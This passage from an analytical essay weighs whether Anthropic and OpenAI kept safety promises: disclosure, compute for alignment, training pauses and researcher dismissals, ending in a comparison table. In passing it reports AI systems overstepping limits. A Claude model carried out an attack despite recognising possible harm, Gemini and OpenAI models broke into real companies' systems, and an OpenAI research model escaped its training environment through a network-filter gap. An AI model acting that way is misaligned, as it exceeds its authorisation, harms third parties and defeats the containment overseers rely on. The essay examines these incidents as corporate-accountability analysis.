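Staying silent could have harmed Anthropic more than disclosing the incident. Anthropic had to notify the affected agencies, and any of them might have spoken to reporters. Investors could also have sued if the prospectus had left out an important known incident. Securities law is therefore a good alternative explanation for the disclosure, and if it is the right one, the planned listing made Anthropic more open.

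In September Anthropic published a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 carried out an attack while acknowledging that it might be doing real harm. Anthropic could probably have told investors about the incident without publishing the transcript. Bot Mutiny notes that Google, which has an ordinary corporate structure, did not disclose that its Gemini model had guessed its way into three real companies' websites until the Wall Street Journal approached it. One comparison can't show that Anthropic's structure made the difference, but it suggests that disclosure wasn't automatic.

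Conrad Stosz of Transluce, one of the outside organisations that assess OpenAI's models, welcomed the report but said it showed the need for independent verification. Readers can judge only the incidents that Anthropic found and chose to describe.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

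This promise looked unusually precise because it gave a number, but it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's total then tripled every year, the promised amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three. Many readers probably thought the promise also covered a fifth of any computing power OpenAI added later.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company broke up their team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled for computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". That month Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team in reporting that the team never received its 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

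OpenAI disbanded the team that was meant to use the computing power. It could still argue that the four years run until July 2027 and that safety work elsewhere in the company counts, but it has published no accounts that would let anyone check.

OpenAI was short of chips, and people inside the company could easily see that keeping the promise meant giving the team chips that could otherwise have trained or run products. Nobody outside the company had a right to demand the promised computing power. The nonprofit's board had the authority to insist on it, and Sutskever himself sat on that board until the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. There is no public evidence that the board ever insisted.

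### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's safety policy required strong safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical threshold. According to Fortune (2026), this requirement committed the company to pause development while it worked on the safeguards. OpenAI paused development in August 2026, six months after Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause.

OpenAI halted two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many research projects involving its Astra model or cybersecurity also stopped until they could meet a stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

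OpenAI deserves credit for starting to slow down before its rule clearly applied. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited only "preliminary evidence" that Astra might reach the threshold, and OpenAI did not confirm this until 1 September.

This is the best evidence in any of the eight cases that a safety policy affected a costly decision. OpenAI had written the rule before the model approached the threshold, and it then did roughly what the rule required. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems, and another attack would have been a disaster for a company planning an IPO. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that breach, though it said the breach had made them more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI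 had also told the White House about its plan to delay Astra.

The delay was short, and OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes employee resignations, former researchers' public warnings and a shortage of computing power as the background to the company's new caution. The shortage does little to explain the August delay, because it came from heavy use of Astra after its release.

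On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped its training environment through a gap in the network filter, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Beijing Business Today reported that OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that the company said it would not restart the training run involved. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers kept running.

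The two pauses took up about 25 days in two months, a real sacrifice in a close race, but a smaller one than withdrawing a product, because paying customers lost nothing. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The September pause is harder to attribute to the policy. The requirement for safeguards during development may have applied, but any company that finds a gap in its containment has good reason to stop and fix it. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

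The Foundation's safety committee could have ordered both pauses, but no public evidence shows that it did. It may have pressed for them privately, since Kolter had testified that it requested delays to earlier models.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

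OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

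OpenAI promises in its published policy on raising concerns not to retaliate against staff who report problems in good faith. Keeping such a promise can harm a company, because an employee who warns an outside evaluator may also reveal trade secrets or delay a release.

Both accounts could be partly true. If a researcher sent METR a document that described a real danger but also contained details of an unreleased model, the company could punish the leak while sincerely denying that it was punishing the warning. Colleagues might still conclude that warnings are risky. To choose between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what permission they had, and how OpenAI had treated similar leaks unrelated to safety.

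California's SB 53 legally protects some AI safety staff, but mainly when they report serious dangers to officials or to people with authority inside the company. It may not cover a message to a private evaluator. OpenAI's decision in November to let METR examine its models is some evidence that it did not want to shut METR out, but it doesn't show whether employees feel free to speak candidly to METR.

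### The cases compared

No public evidence shows that a charter duty, a trust or a nonprofit made the company keep a promise in any of the eight cases. The Mythos case comes closest, because of the trustees' reported influence. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power when it fired Altman in November 2023, but people still dispute whether it was defending the mission.

All eight cases also happened while the company involved was still private. As of early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for less than three weeks, and OpenAI was still private. The closest test at an already listed company is Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Google eventually deleted that pledge.

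| Promise | Cost of keeping it | What the company did | What enforced the promise | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | A $200 million contract, other federal business and political favour | Refused to drop the bans, and sued | Contract terms, which management chose to keep | Founders' convictions |
| OpenAI: no military use, deleted in 2024 | The Pentagon's business | Accepted "all lawful purposes" with some limits | Nothing | Not needed, because the promise had gone |
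| Anthropic: delay a dangerous model if it has a clear lead | Perhaps $1 billion in sales | Restricted Mythos Preview for about two months | Perhaps the trustees, informally | Scarce computing power, and fear of lawsuits and regulation |
| Anthropic: openness about its models' behaviour | Bad publicity before the IPO, and limits on testing | Disclosed the incidents, 83 days after the false tip | Nothing in its public-benefit structure | Securities law, and agencies that already knew |
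| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for alignment | Chips it wanted for products | Reportedly never delivered it, and broke up the team | Nothing | Not needed, because it reportedly broke the promise |
| OpenAI: safeguards during development of a Critical model (August) | Two weeks of training, and a longer hold on its largest run | Paused before it had confirmed the threshold | Its safety policy, probably | The Hugging Face breach, and pressure from officials |
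| OpenAI: the same promise (September) | About 11 days of training and evaluation | Paused, and abandoned the run | Its safety policy, possibly | The need to repair its containment |
| OpenAI: no retaliation against staff who raise concerns | Possible leaks and delays | Fired three researchers, for disputed reasons | Nothing so far | OpenAI's account that they mishandled sensitive information |
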